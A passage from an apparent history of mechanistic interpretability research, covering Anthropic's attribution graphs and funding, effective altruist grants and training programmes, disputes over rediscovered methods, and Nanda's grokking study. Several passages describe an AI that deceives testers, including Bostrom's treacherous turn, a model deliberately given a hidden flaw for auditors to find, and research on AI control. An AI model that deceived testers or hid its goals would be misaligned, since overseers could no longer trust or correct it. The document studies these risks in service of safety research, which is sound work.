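A graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its predictions on the real model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it answer with something other than a capital. Finally, the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".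 The shortcut exists, but the answer clearly depended on the intermediate step. This last test follows the same logic as the interchange intervention that academics had applied to BERT five years earlier.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are selected successes, and even those capture only a small part of what the model does. The method also takes the attention shares as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attends where it does, which was half of the explanation in 2021. The Dallas case is convincing evidence that a large model sometimes reasons in two steps, but it gives little indication of how often models do so.

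### The first investors and the later ones

Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021 and said it would develop, among other things, tools to make models more interpretable. It raised a second round in 2022.

| Round | Total | Leader | Other investors named by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series A, 2021 | $124 million | Jaan Tallinn | James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, Eric Schmidt |
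| Series B, 2022 | $580 million | Sam Bankman-Fried | Caroline Ellison, James McClave, Nishad Singh, Jaan Tallinn, the Center for Emerging Risk Research |

Neither announcement breaks the total down by investor. Tallinn and Moskovitz were also major donors to AI safety, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy. Bankman-Fried, the chief executive of FTX, publicly called himself an effective altruist. Ellison and Singh held senior positions in his companies. The Center for Emerging Risk Research is now called Polaris Ventures, according to the wiki of the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The group of investors was somewhat wider than this, since it included Schmidt, who had run Google.

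Anthropic was probably an EA-funded group in 2022, judging by the main sources of its known funding. But these investors bought shares and could expect a profit, so their motives are harder to interpret than those of grantmakers. An investor may have wanted safer AI, a good return, or both.

Commercial investment soon exceeded these sums. In 2023 a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital joined Anthropic's board in connection with its third funding round. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts Backers in Focus as Key Terms Remain Open* (2026), the Series H round raised $65 billion and valued the company at $965 billion. That round was about 92 times as large as the first two combined. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's application to list its shares, puts the total raised at $141 billion, of which $131 billion was still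 on hand. Even if people close to effective altruism had supplied all the money in the first two rounds, that money would be half of one per cent of the total.

This percentage is a poor measure of how much the early money mattered. In 2022, when Anthropic had about 40 employees, the two rounds were the only financing it had announced. Anthropic had to survive its first two years before investors could put $65 billion into it. Other investors might have provided the early money instead, but there is no way to check.

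The dates support premise 3 for the research programme as a whole. Olah had begun explaining neurons by their weights in 2018, and *Zoom In* appeared fourteen months before Anthropic announced its first funding round. The dates count against the premise for language models, since Anthropic already had the money from Tallinn and Moskovitz seven months before the first paper on them. The FTX money came later, in the second round. When Anthropic announced that round, it already listed its work on small language models and on the source of pattern-matching in large ones among its progress, so Bankman-Fried's investment is unlikely to have paid for the discovery of induction heads. It may well have helped to pay for *Toy Models of Superposition*, which came out later that year.

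As with Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, outsiders cannot tell how much of either funding round went to interpretability research, because no public account divides Anthropic's spending by team. Elhage and colleagues say that access to the company's models made all their interpretability research possible, so spending on other teams also helped them.

### Why Anthropic pays for interpretability

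Amodei's essay contains the fullest explanation by one of the company's leaders. Its main argument is that a model that had learned to deceive people would behave well whenever they tested it, so its behaviour cannot settle whether it is honest. Examining its internal workings might, provided developers do not also train the model to pass that examination. Amodei therefore compares interpretability to a brain scan that doctors use to check whether a treatment is working.

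In the essay, Amodei called for faster progress on interpretability. He thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist by 2026 or 2027, but expected interpretability to take five to ten years to become a reliable diagnostic tool. Anthropic had the more ambitious goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. In an exercise at the company, one team deliberately gave a model a hidden flaw and several other teams tried to find it. Some of the successful teams used interpretability tools, which is encouraging, though the flaw was artificial.

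Anthropic also has a commercial motive. Amodei notes that some uses of AI, such as mortgage decisions, legally require an explanation, and he expects interpretability to give Anthropic an advantage in such industries. He says rivals who dislike this prospect should invest more in interpretability themselves. Most of the essay concerns safety, although a company could fund the work for commercial reasons alone.

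Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US financial regulator on 26 October. In Mowshowitz's reading, the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem, because the company wants to claim a great mission while sounding as normal as possible. The filing was written to sell shares, so it is weak evidence of why the founders originally wanted interpretability research.

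Neither Amodei's essay nor the announcements of the first two funding rounds mention effective altruism. Embarrassment over FTX might explain the omission from the 2025 essay, but not from the announcements, which were published in 2021 and early 2022, before the exchange collapsed. A company looking for customers and investors has little reason to discuss a philosophical movement, so the omissions are very weak evidence of what its founders believed.

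### How much of the field is at Anthropic

Author lists give a rough idea of the team's size. The Clarity team had five members in 2020, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* has 27 authors. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic also credits people who build tools and infrastructure. The 2021 paper has 25 authors, most of whom contributed in that way, while four did the core research.

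Computing power is harder to measure. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that Anthropic's filing shows $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Both figures cover the whole company, and most of that capacity will presumably go to training and running models. For some studies, access to a model's weights matters more than the amount of computing power. Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so researchers elsewhere cannot make an attribution graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

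Other groups often follow Anthropic's choice of method. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit Anthropic's reports with making the term "mechanistic interpretability" mainstream, and say that its work often becomes a focus for the whole mechanistic community. Their main example is the "flurry" of research on sparse autoencoders after *Towards Monosemanticity*. They list eleven follow-up works, all dated 2024 and ten from outside Anthropic, but these examples don't show how often the field follows Anthropic.

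The same thing happened on a smaller scale with induction heads. In a 2023 note added to the framework paper, Olah reported that several researchers had reproduced the results, and that Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research had used causal scrubbing to describe the heads more rigorously. This influence is one reason a change in the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, such as the one in December 2026, matters to researchers who have never worked there. Amodei wanted the work to be less concentrated. He wrote that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had "some interpretability efforts" but should give them more resources, and that the field needed many more academics and independent researchers.

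## Grants and training programmes from effective altruist funders

In October 2021, Open Philanthropy invited researchers to apply for grants in four areas of AI alignment, one of which was mechanistic interpretability. This seems to be the effective altruism movement's first grant programme to seek mechanistic interpretability research specifically. Open Philanthropy had already helped fund the Distill Prize and OpenAI, but neither grant was specifically for this research.

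### A call that Olah wrote

Open Philanthropy offered up to $1 million per project, for up to two years, to anyone working in academia, in industry or alone. Asya Bergal and Nick Beckstead ran the call for proposals, but Olah, who was by then at Anthropic, wrote the part on interpretability. Bergal and Beckstead (2021) posted his text on the Alignment Forum as *Interpretability*, under their own names, so that he would not feel obliged to answer comments.

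Olah asked for research that turns a network's parameters into algorithms people can understand, and expected most of it to resemble the Circuits thread. He preferred a rigorous account of one small part of a model to a looser account of the whole. The long-term goal was to understand an entire modern network, and he suggested three ways to tell whether someone had done so:

- They have a theory of what every neuron does, and can show that if the theory is right for one layer, the weights produce the features it predicts in the next.
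- They can explain every parameter, such as each weight between the wheel detector and the car detector in InceptionV1.
- They can rebuild the network with weights set by hand, without consulting the original.

Olah noted that the work on curve circuits had roughly achieved all three. Open Philanthropy was therefore defining success by tests the Circuits programme had already passed on a small scale, which is further evidence that the funder was taking up existing work.

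The reasons Olah gave for the research came more from the AI safety community. He distinguished known safety problems, which developers can find by testing and correct with human feedback, from problems nobody has thought to test for. His extreme example was the "treacherous turn" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI with harmful goals behaves well until people release it. Amodei later relied on the same argument in his essay on interpretability.

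Suppose 10 of 100 models are deceptive and all 100 pass a behavioural test. The chance that any one of them is deceptive is still 10 per cent. If researchers can also inspect the models' algorithms, and catch half of the deceptive ones without wrongly flagging any others, the chance among the remaining models falls to 5 in 95, or about 5 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why someone who takes Bostrom's argument seriously would want even an imperfect way to look inside a model.

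The safety argument also influenced Olah's request for methods that could discover unexpected algorithms without assuming in advance what a network computes. Strictly applied, this requirement would have excluded much academic work, since a linear probe needs labels for a known property and an interchange intervention starts from a proposed algorithm. Open Philanthropy cannot have held to this requirement for long, because it later funded Atticus Geiger, who had helped develop interchange interventions.

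An unpublished method would count against premise 1. Olah came closest to describing one when he asked whether researchers could "unfold" a network with polysemantic neurons into a larger one whose neurons each had a single meaning. Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition* a year later. But Olah was stating a problem, and academics had already published sparse dictionaries, including one for BERT the same year he asked. He also suggested "model diffing", finding the differences between two models so that auditors need to check only those, as programmers do when they review changes to code. Even if that was new, the idea was Olah's, and the funder only helped to circulate it.

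Applicants had to explain how their project would reduce the chance that power-seeking AI would deprive people of influence over the future. Open Philanthropy said it would examine these explanations critically but wanted most of each proposal to be about the research itself. Academics who had never needed to mention AI takeover now had a financial reason to do so. Meanwhile, some alignment researchers were only starting to take an interest in interpretability. Paul Christiano commented under Olah's text that he was very excited about such research but had not worked in the area.

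### Grants to academics in 2022

Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) reports total funding of $14,459,002 across all research directions. A version updated in March 2024 reports $15,700,072. The later version adds three academics to the list of recipients, including Surya Ganguli of Stanford for interpretability. It also omits four people who had been listed without an institution, two of whom, Monte MacDiarmid and Kevin Wang, were listed for interpretability. The additions probably account for the extra $1.24 million, but neither version gives individual amounts. Both versions introduce their lists with the word "include", so the lists may be incomplete, and a missing name does not prove that Open Philanthropy cancelled a grant.

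All five interpretability recipients on the later list are academics:

- David Bau, Northeastern University
- Eugene Belilovsky, Concordia University
- Ruth Fong, Princeton University
- Surya Ganguli, Stanford University
- Roger Grosse, University of Toronto

The list has 23 names. If each person received an equal share, about $3.4 million went to interpretability. Bau and Fong had both published on the subject in 2017, Bau with *Network Dissection* and Fong with a method that masks parts of an image to find which ones matter. Open Philanthropy funded them about five years after they had started this work.

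### Later grants and what they paid for

Bau's laboratory continued to receive support. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University* (2023) records a grant for the postdoctoral researcher Sam Marks to work on mechanistic interpretability and two larger grants for Bau's research on language models. Few of the other large grants had such a specific purpose.

Redwood Research, a non-profit started in 2021, and Apollo Research, a London group run by Marius Hobbhahn, received general support that they could spend as they chose. Apollo develops safety tests for AI models and works on governance as well as interpretability. Timaeus, which studies how a network's structure develops during training, received money for its operating expenses.

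Other grants paid for training. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research* (2024) describes MATS as a programme of seminars and supervised research in alignment, interpretability and governance. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a short course in London. The grants it received grew from $18,800 in early 2023 to $318,272 (Good Ventures, *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, 2024) and then $1,037,061 (Good Ventures, *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, 2025).

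| Purpose | Recipient | Award date | Amount | Announced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Northeastern University | November 2022 | $562,128 | Open Philanthropy |
| Interpretability | Northeastern University, for Marks | September 2023 | $116,072 | Open Philanthropy |
| Interpretability | Northeastern University | 2024 | $1,095,017 | Open Philanthropy |
| Interpretability, with courses and mentoring | Geiger's research group | Not stated | $737,000 | Open Philanthropy |
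| Interpretability | FAR AI | Not stated | $50,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| General support | Redwood Research, four grants | 2021 | $9,420,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| General support | Redwood Research | August 2022 | $10,700,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| General support | Redwood Research | 2023 | $5,300,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| General support | Apollo Research | After June 2023 | $2,178,700 | Open Philanthropy |
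| Operating expenses | Timaeus, two grants | Not stated | $1,557,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Training | ARENA | February 2023 | $18,800 | Open Philanthropy |
| Training | ARENA, through AI Safety Support | 2023 | $146,165 | Open Philanthropy |
| Training | ARENA, through Conjecture | 2023 | $223,569 | Open Philanthropy |
| Training | MATS, two grants | June 2024 | $3,382,029 | Open Philanthropy |
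| Training | ARENA | July 2024 | $318,272 | Good Ventures |
| Training | ARENA | January 2025 | $1,037,061 | Good Ventures |
| Training | MATS, two grants | 2025 | $2,321,550 | Open Philanthropy |

These grants add up to about $39.2 million. Only $2.6 million was specifically for interpretability, while $29.2 million was for general support or operating expenses and $7.4 million for training. The movement's contribution to interpretability therefore looks 15 times larger if one counts all the grants than if one counts only those specifically for interpretability. The true figure is somewhere in between. The table also leaves out some grants, such as Apollo's of June 2023 and MATS's of November 2023.

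Redwood accounts for most of the uncertainty. It described a well-known circuit in GPT-2 and developed causal scrubbing, but it also spent money on training a language model never to describe injuries, and on shared offices for AI safety groups. It later moved towards research on AI control, meaning ways to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned.

Other funders close to the movement played smaller documented roles. The Long-Term Future Fund supported one author of Cunningham and colleagues' 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders. The FTX Future Fund awarded Redwood $6.6 million, but Redwood never received it.

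The dates support premise 3. Redwood received its first grants the year after *Zoom In* and the first academic papers on activation patching appeared, and the first grants specifically for interpretability came in 2022. But grants made after the field began could still have come early in the development of a particular idea. Bau was already well known for his interpretability research when Open Philanthropy funded him, whereas Redwood received its general support before it published its work on circuits. Without that support, causal scrubbing might not exist, at least in its present form.

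### How Neel Nanda entered the field

The movement's career advice brought in at least one important researcher before the movement made its first grants for interpretability. In 2020, Neel Nanda was finishing a mathematics degree at Cambridge and choosing between a master's and a job in quantitative finance. He had been reading about the risks of AI for years but wasn't sure whether to work on them. 80,000 Hours put him in touch with AI safety researchers and helped him find an internship at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He also interned at DeepMind and at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

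Olah then offered Nanda a job at Anthropic, where he became one of the four core researchers on the 2021 paper about transformers. Nanda left after a few months to work independently. 80,000 Hours dates his move to DeepMind to 2022, but Filan (2023) introduced him as an independent researcher in a podcast interview published that February, so 2023 is more likely.

In *About Me*, Nanda writes that he considers himself part of the effective altruism community and that his main goal is to reduce existential risk from AI. He was sceptical of longtermism, the view that protecting the far future should be a priority, but thought AI was dangerous enough to people alive today to justify that goal.

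Nanda's career fits premise 3 well, because he joined a programme that Olah had started in 2018. It also shows the limits of premise 1, because an effective altruist helped develop the research's ideas once it turned to language models. 80,000 Hours has a reason to emphasise its own role, since it uses the story to advertise its advice. But it also reports that Nanda thinks he chose Anthropic partly for the wrong reasons, giving too little weight to Olah's mentoring and to how much he enjoyed interpretability compared with other machine learning.

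### MATS

Nanda had to arrange his own year of internships. MATS, which began in late 2021, offers newcomers a more organised route. Participants work with a mentor for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London and receive $1,250 a week, help with housing and a computing budget. Most of those who apply for a further 6 to 12 months of funded research are accepted.

MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* reports 631 participants and more than 220 research papers, and says that 75 per cent of alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Their employers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood, Apollo, the UK's AI Security Institute and Bau's laboratory.

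Many of the participants did not study interpretability. According to MATS, it featured in 52 per cent of the presentations by the winter 2023–24 cohort. At that rate, about 330 of the 631 participants would have worked on it. The real number is probably lower, because MATS also has tracks in policy, computer security and biosecurity.

In 2024, MATS surveyed the roughly 157 alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46 per cent) replied. Of those who replied, 49 per cent had jobs or internships in AI alignment or control and 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently, a total of 78 per cent, or about 56 people. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of those who didn't reply had stayed in the field, to 90 per cent, if all of them had. It may well be below 78 per cent, because people with successful careers in alignment were probably more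 likely to reply.

Of the respondents asked about their publications, 78 per cent thought the work possibly or probably would not have happened without MATS. The most common type of publication was a LessWrong post. Only 20 per cent of respondents had a doctorate.

The winter 2022–23 cohort of 58 people was especially influential. MATS lists among its participants Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo, and Jesse Hoogland, who founded Timaeus. Hobbhahn says that Apollo almost certainly would not exist without MATS, where its founders learned to trust one another. A survey respondent said that Timaeus's research agenda would probably have appeared without MATS, but more than a year later.

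Wes Gurnee, from the same cohort, used probes to look for more than 100 features in seven language models, and later co-led the writing of Anthropic's paper on attribution graphs. His training in a programme funded by the effective altruism movement therefore included probing, an academic method from outside the movement.

The cohort also worked on activation addition, a technique for steering a language model as it writes. Researchers run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtract one activation vector from the other. If the vectors were (3, 1) for "Love" and (1, 2) for "Hate", the difference would be (2, −1). Adding this to an activation of (0, 4) at some point in a new text would change it to (2, 3) and make the text more positive. The method needs no training and works with a single pair of prompts.

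Three of the seven people who wrote the paper on activation addition were MATS participants, and a fourth, MacDiarmid, was on Open Philanthropy's first list of grantees. In this case, people with effective altruist funding did more than expand an existing research programme, though their work had a precedent in earlier research on steering vectors by Subramani and colleagues, which the paper cites.

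### Selecting and teaching newcomers

Nanda now supervises MATS participants himself. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, he asks applicants to spend about 12 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice and write up what they learned. The best 32 or so do five weeks of paid online study, ending with a two-week project in pairs. About eight then go on to 12 weeks of in-person research, aiming to write a paper. According to 80,000 Hours, he has mentored about 50 people over four years, seven of whom were at leading AI companies. Nanda attributes his own success mostly to luck, including entering the field at the right time.

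Redwood tried to train a much larger group at once. In October 2022, *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)* (Nadeau, Xander123 et al., 2022) invited applications for a research programme that winter. The month-long programme brought in 30 to 50 junior researchers, who each tried to explain some behaviour of a small language model.

Redwood Research thought causal scrubbing had made such a large group practical. Before then, there had been no clear standard for judging an explanation, so checking many people's work would have been slow and unreliable. Researchers could use causal scrubbing to reject a wrong explanation automatically, although not to prove one right. Redwood also ran the programme to find people to hire.

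REMIX was more useful for finding staff than for starting a lasting research programme. By spring 2023, three employees of ARC Evals, the AI testing group now called METR, had come through Redwood's training and recruitment efforts. Redwood was already moving away from interpretability.

ARENA teaches skills and leaves most research to later programmes. Its main course spends one week on interpretability, during which participants build a small transformer and reproduce results on induction heads, superposition and sparse autoencoders. The summer 2026 course had 571 applicants, and 26 people completed it. Six of them had full-time AI safety jobs due to start within four months, but ARENA notes that all six had secured these before the course began.

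The previous course, in January and February 2026, had 29 participants, including seven software engineers and seven current or recent doctoral students. By the end, four were in recruitment processes for AI safety jobs and another 24 were applying or planning to apply. ARENA reports that participants rated their own skill in mechanistic interpretability at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 7.0 after it, though such ratings may partly reflect confidence.

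The course selects people who are likely to work on AI safety, and it advertises on the 80,000 Hours job board. Its success at producing safety researchers is therefore weak evidence that it changes people's career plans. Participants thought they would have needed 3.2 weeks to learn the week's interpretability material on their own, which is stronger evidence of the course's value.

### Where 29 researchers worked

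By 2025, people from these organisations were a large part of the field. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the review that Apollo compiled for Schmidt Sciences, has 29 authors, whose affiliations give a rough picture of where they worked:

| Type of organisation | Authors | Affiliations |
|---|---|---|
| University | 9 | MIT (3), Northeastern (2), Harvard, King's College London with Imperial College London, Tel Aviv, Melbourne |
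| Company | 7 | Anthropic (3), Google DeepMind (2), Goodfire, Leap Laboratories |
| EA-funded group | 9 | Apollo (6), MATS, Timaeus, Geiger's research group |
| Doubtful | 4 | Decode Research, EleutherAI, FAR AI, METR |

Universities and EA-funded groups each account for 31 per cent of the authors, and companies for 24 per cent. The remaining 14 per cent are from four groups that are neither universities nor ordinary companies, and it is unclear where most of these groups' income has come from. FAR AI, for example, has both effective altruist and other backers. If all four count as EA-funded, the EA-funded share rises to 45 per cent.

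Some other classifications are also open to question. The entries for Timaeus and Geiger's group are based on only a few known grants. Anthropic was probably an EA-funded group in 2022, but by 2025 commercial investors had supplied far more of its money than EA funders had. Jeff Wu, one of Anthropic's three authors on the review, worked on it before joining the company.

Apollo's role affects the count most, because an organisation that compiles a review will naturally include many of its own staff. Without Apollo's six authors, the share from EA-funded groups falls to 3 of 23 (13 per cent) and the share from universities rises to 39 per cent. Counting organisations instead of people gives a similar result, with only 4 of the 18 clearly EA-funded. These figures are probably a better guide to the wider field, although Apollo also helped to choose the other participants.

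However, the listed affiliations omit many ties to the movement. Bau is listed under Northeastern University, but Open Philanthropy had been funding his laboratory since 2022. Nanda, listed under Google DeepMind, was a mentor for the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort, as were Lee Sharkey of Apollo, Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR AI and Stephen Casper of MIT, according to an announcement on the EA Forum. Every row of the table therefore included a MATS mentor. Hoogland, Joseph Bloom of Decode Research and Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Laboratories had been MATS participants, and Joseph Miller gave MATS itself as his affiliation. In total, at least eight of the 29 had taught, studied or worked at MATS, more than worked at any single organisation in the table.

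## The two research communities and the charge of rediscovery

When Anthropic's researchers turned to language models in 2021, academics had been studying how such models work internally for about five years. Most of the newcomers who followed Anthropic did not join the academics, and by 2023 there was a separate second community. By then, some academics were complaining publicly that it kept announcing things they already knew.

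Saphra and Wiegreffe call the split a historical accident. Mechanistic interpretability started in image research, where its goals were new, and then moved to language without consulting the researchers already working there. Machine learning researchers of the time could easily overlook those researchers. At ICML 2020, a major machine learning conference, over three times as many papers referred to the main computer vision conference as to any ACL (computational linguistics) conference.

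### Forums, chat groups and invited workshops

Many of the newcomers had no background in language research, and some had none in machine learning. They often came because they believed that language models posed an existential risk and that understanding the models might reduce it. They posted on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, ran a reading group on Discord, talked on Slack and met at invitation-only workshops. Conjecture's *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022) summarises discussions among some independent researchers and researchers at Conjecture, Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and DeepMind, none of which is a university.

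The community's teaching materials widened the gap. Filan described Nanda in early 2023 as producing resources to help build the field, and Nanda's 2022 guide became one of the most popular. It distinguished mechanistic interpretability from other interpretability work by its "culture" and "research taste", not by a technical definition. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that popular guides often begin their language-model reading with work from 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer could finish one without reading about the probes of 2016 or the patching experiments of 2020. As late as 2024, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* described the most accessible introductions as scattered across blogs and lists.

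Each side could misunderstand why the other was absent. The newcomers may have thought that academics who never appeared on the forums weren't interested, but many academics didn't know that people were discussing their subject there.

Some AI safety researchers had mundane reasons for not publishing in academic venues. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they didn't, and they said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports these answers, along with Marius Hobbhahn's complaint that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Transformer is a news site whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, so it had no obvious reason to be hard on the community.

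### The case against publishing

Others worried that publishing could do harm, because someone who understands why a network works may be able to build a more powerful one. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) took up this worry in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* after H3, a new language model design, appeared. According to a comment under *Interpretability externalities case study*, some AI safety researchers on Twitter saw H3 as an advance in AI capabilities that had come out of interpretability.

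Hobbhahn and Chan knew of very few earlier gains in AI capabilities that had depended on interpretability. But this was only mildly reassuring, because interpretability might have been too primitive to help anyone. They expected better tools to be more useful for making AI both safer and more powerful. They recommended publishing low-risk work widely and showing the riskiest work to a few trusted people and organisations first.

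They also collected opinions from other researchers:

- Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted a large community that shared its results internally but kept them from the rest of the world.
- Nanda opposed secrecy. He wanted academics to join, which meant accepting some people who were excited about more capable AI, and he thought beginners worried about this far too much.
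- Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, thought that if work was too risky to publish, it was often better not to do it.

Few of them wanted general secrecy, so the argument explains only part of the community's isolation. Ordinary reasons, such as the wish to publish quickly and a lack of practice in writing papers, probably kept more work out of academic venues.

### How much of the work was a repeat

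In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, who had worked on the early probes, criticised one new paper for ignoring about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Saphra and Wiegreffe collected these and similar complaints.

Casper made much the same charge from inside the AI safety community, and said he often heard people there advise junior researchers to start projects rather than read much. He also said on the podcast AXRP that most interpretability research in AI safety aimed at basic understanding, and that more of it should produce tools for finding and fixing faults.

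Most of the strongest examples come from Saphra and Wiegreffe or from Casper. A reader of Casper's argument suggested the one about causal scrubbing.

| Earlier work | Later work | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching, 2020 | Nanda's guide, 2022, which credits ROME | Same method, wrong credit |
| Sparse autoencoder for word vectors, 2018 | Sparse autoencoders for activations, 2023 | Same method, new use |
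| Interchange interventions, 2020 | Causal scrubbing, 2022 | Variant |
| Steering vectors, 2022 | Activation addition, 2023 | Variant |
| Probes trained without labels, 2021 | Probe trained on pairs of true and false statements, 2022 | Variant |
| Research on entangled representations, from 2012 | Polysemanticity and superposition, 2020 and 2022 | Overlapping problem, different theory |
| Studies of single attention heads, 2019 | Induction heads, 2022 | New result |

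Activation patching is the clearest case of misplaced credit. Nanda's guide attributed it to ROME, the 2022 study of stored facts, although Vig's and Geiger's groups had used it two years earlier. ROME's use of random noise is only a minor variation on their method. Still, no newcomer took credit for activation patching, and ROME also came from academics, so the guide did credit the academic community.

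Casper's main example, entanglement, is harder to judge. Since 2012, researchers had studied networks whose neurons mix several properties, and *Zoom In* mentioned this literature without citing any of it. Entanglement overlaps with superposition but isn't identical to it. Suppose two features have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) in a layer of two neurons. Both neurons respond to both features, so the features are entangled, but turning the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own neuron. If the same layer carries three features, no rotation can give each one its own neuron, and this is the case that superposition is a theory about. Casper has a stronger case that the older literature had useful methods for training networks to be less entangled, and that the new vocabulary made those methods harder to find.

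Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves accept that induction heads were new. Earlier studies had described attention heads individually rather than in pairs. The charge of ignoring earlier work also fails for activation addition and Anthropic's sparse autoencoders, because the papers on them cite that work.

Only one of the seven examples plainly repeats earlier work, even though critics picked most of them to show repetition. The newcomers read too little, but they copied or duplicated much less than the angriest posts suggest.

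### Different names and different aims

Some forum readers defended the community, arguing that groups in every science study the same thing under different names and that nobody can read everything. They added that two people working on the same idea are rarely doing the same thing technically, and that starting afresh can even help a field.

This is a good answer to complaints about vocabulary, but a poor one when the older literature contains a warning. By 2019, academics knew that probes needed controls and simple baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues learned much the same lesson about sparse autoencoders in 2025. Knowing the history would have given them a reason to be suspicious earlier, though it would not have guaranteed a better experiment.

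The newcomers also drew people and attention to interpretability, and Saphra and Wiegreffe credit them with its new popularity. When Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech asked people about to start doctorates which area excited them most, the overwhelming answer was mechanistic interpretability. This interest benefits academics who need students, but it has no bearing on whether the newcomers' results were new.

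### An algorithm for addition on a circle

The best test of whether the newcomers found anything new is probably a study that Nanda did after leaving Anthropic. Nanda and Lieberum posted the first version, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, on the Alignment Forum in August 2022. Nanda, Chan and colleagues gave a fuller analysis in an academic paper, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023).

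Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 20 makes 7. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It quickly got all of these right but failed on the others, which suggests that it had memorised its answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it suddenly learned to answer the other pairs. OpenAI researchers had discovered this delayed success and named it grokking.

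Nanda found that the trained network treats numbers as positions on a circle. A clock works the same way with 12 positions. To add 10 and 3, turn the hand 300 degrees and then another 90, and it points to 1. The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine, and combines them with two formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

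For 300 and 90 degrees, the cosine is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87 × 1) = 0.87 and the sine is −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, or one o'clock.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this result. On the clock, the number 1 gets a score of 1, but its neighbours 12 and 2 get 0.87, which is too close. Another hand, which turns 150 degrees per hour, fixes this because it gives both neighbours −0.87. With the two hands' scores added together, the number 1 gets 2 and no other number gets more than 1.

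The real network has 113 positions and uses five hands, each turning at a different speed. Its score for an answer c to the sum a + b is approximately

Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

where αₖ is the weight of each hand. This formula explains 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues give four kinds of evidence that the network really works this way:

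- The activations rise and fall in regular waves as the input numbers increase.
- The weights that turn neurons into answers fit a pattern of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of the five speeds, almost perfectly.
- Of the 512 neurons, 433 respond mainly to waves of a single speed.
- Removing any one of the five speeds from the network's scores makes its predictions much worse. Removing everything except the five reduces the error by 70 per cent.

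The last result is the most convincing. The network did better without what the explanation had left out, and it should have done worse if any of that had been important.

Because the researchers knew the algorithm, they could also track how it formed, and they found that the sudden jump in performance on new pairs was the end of a gradual process. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the network relied more and more on the five speeds, while its performance on new pairs hardly changed. That performance jumped between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

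Earlier papers on grokking had described when it happens and offered general theories, such as a random walk among solutions that fit the training data equally well. Barak and colleagues had shown in 2022 that hidden progress could precede a sudden improvement, but their work started from theory. None of this research had recovered the algorithm from a trained network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) calls Nanda's study the first interpretability work in this area. Geiger's interchange interventions would not have been enough to find the algorithm either, because they test one that researchers already have in mind, and the one Nanda found came as a surprise.

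The result was therefore new, though narrow. The analysis took much manual work on a tiny network and could not predict when grokking would happen. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the approach to other mathematical operations. Later researchers found that different training settings can produce different mechanisms for the same addition task, so the circle is not the only solution. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometry in a network that generates images, which shows that it is not limited to one network design.

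Nanda later wrote in a review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* that people overrate the algorithm, and that the main achievement was proving that such reverse engineering is possible. Nanda also thought that going viral on Twitter had done more to spread the work than peer review had, and that peer review was tedious but made the writing and experiments much better. ICLR accepted the paper and ranked it among its top 25 per cent.

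### Earlier ideas that the newcomers did not inherit

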